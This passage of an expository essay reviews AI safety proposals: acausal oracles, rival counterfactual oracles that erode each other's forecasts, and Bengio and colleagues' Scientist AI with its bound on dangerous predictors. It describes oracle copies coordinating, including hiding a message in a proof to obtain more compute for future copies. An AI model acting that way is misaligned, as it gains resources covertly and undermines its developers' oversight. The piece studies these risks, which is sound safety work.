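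Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that reasons this way acausal, because it takes account of non-causal connections between its choice and the world. They warn that such reasoning can cancel the benefit of restricting an oracle to the current question. Training on past data can't reveal the problem, because a clever acausal oracle gives the same answers on that data as a causal one.

A commenter in *Contest* described how copies of an oracle at different times might cooperate. An oracle hides a message in a long proof, and someone looking for the message finds it and uses it to get more computing power for future oracles. The oracle does this because it expects that earlier oracles have already done the same for it. A counterfactual oracle would give up almost no reward by helping, since most of its answers earn none anyway.

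Hubinger proposed removing the benefit by subtracting the average loss of the other copies from each copy's own loss, so that they couldn't all gain at once. He then noticed that this wouldn't affect gradient descent, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer that the developers are adjusting. The proposal would therefore change what an ideal maximiser has an incentive to do, but not which model training selects.

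Oracles can also undermine each other without cooperating. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two AI companies ask their own counterfactual oracles about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its own answer, but people do read the other's. Suppose the question has the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p, a probability of 0.3 without any forecast, and a separate 1% chance of erasure for each oracle. The two forecasts then settle where

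p = 0.99(0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.01 × 0.3,

which gives about 39.8%, almost the self-consistent forecast of 40%. The companies have lost nearly all the benefit of the design. They could restore it by using the same random draw, so that both answers disappear together, and each oracle would then forecast 30%. But every company with an influential oracle would have to join in.

This second problem seems more likely than the first because it only requires the oracles to forecast accurately. The first, deliberate cooperation between copies, requires a system to think about its copies and act on the result, which ordinary training doesn't reward.

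### The Scientist AI and its safety bound

Bengio and colleagues try to give an argument from selection for the predictor in their Scientist AI, the part that assigns probabilities to statements. They want the predictor to approach the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point, or prior, and a fixed set of data.

The first step is to change how the data represent text. Suppose a website says that two drugs are safe to take together. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that this website made the claim on a certain date. The data would record only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements as facts. Whether the drugs are safe together is then a hidden variable, which the predictor has to estimate as one possible explanation of why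 the website made the claim.

This is meant to separate "Is it true?" from "What would people say?", the distinction that an evaluation simulator gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume that true facts will be good explanations, because a single fact can account for many claims by different people, and they say experiments should test this assumption. They specify what the conversion of text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. They don't intend to start from an existing language model, because it has already learned to imitate people.

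The second step is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalises or ranks a version of the predictor for the effects of its released answers, or for the effects anyone expects or wants them to have. This rules out reinforcement learning on later outcomes and the company's method of keeping whichever forecaster had the lower loss after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of answers. Developers may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

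The formal version uses symmetry. If two possible futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them must not change how the training treats a predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't drive the number to 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It could still hold the number near zero, since that favours neither direction, and this matters because a world that doesn't change tends to be easy to predict.

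#### What the bound says

Even training that never rewards harm could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the release check in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They sort predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

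R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion with the same R, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times what it was before, and so at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for the whole. The paper also proves that the ideal posterior satisfies the symmetry condition. The bound is reassuring only if R and C are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

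The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor has to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

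However, the assumption that errors are independent is the weak point. A predictor that had learned to treat every cheerful user as safe might make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If 1% of the predictors in a band had the fault, R would be at least 1%, not 10^−20,000. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors could be much more common if their errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

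The argument about C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is plausible for a predictor that would have to plan towards a particular harm, but less convincing for a shared fault like the one about cheerful users, which could spread because it is a simple rule that works on most of the data. Training turns random networks into highly organised ones, and nobody knows how much that changes the share of any particular kind of network.

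#### What the argument leaves out

The bound also measures danger by the ideal posterior's own estimates, so a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss any hazard the data don't reveal and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues further assume that a system based on the ideal posterior would stay within the limit over its whole period of use. Given that assumption, they have a simpler fallback argument that doesn't involve C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the ideal one. This argument doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops earlier.

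The guarantee excludes misuse, adversarial questions and honest mistakes. It covers only a single predictor, so it doesn't address copies that coordinate or rival forecasts that influence each other. It also doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor, or a prior or data set that somebody has designed to steer the answers.

They also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting hidden knowledge. A component called the Explainer has to state the reasons for a prediction in ordinary sentences, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Reasons that sound good but don't support the conclusion should make these probabilities inconsistent and raise the training loss. But this check wouldn't reveal any beliefs that the predictor can't express in sentences. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to systems like the Scientist AI as well as to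 agents.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that others could try to refute their claim about R by collecting predictors with similar losses and searching them for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would show that the claim is false, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it is true, because the search might have missed them. The bands that matter most are also the hardest to sample, because random parameters almost never produce a predictor as accurate as a trained one.
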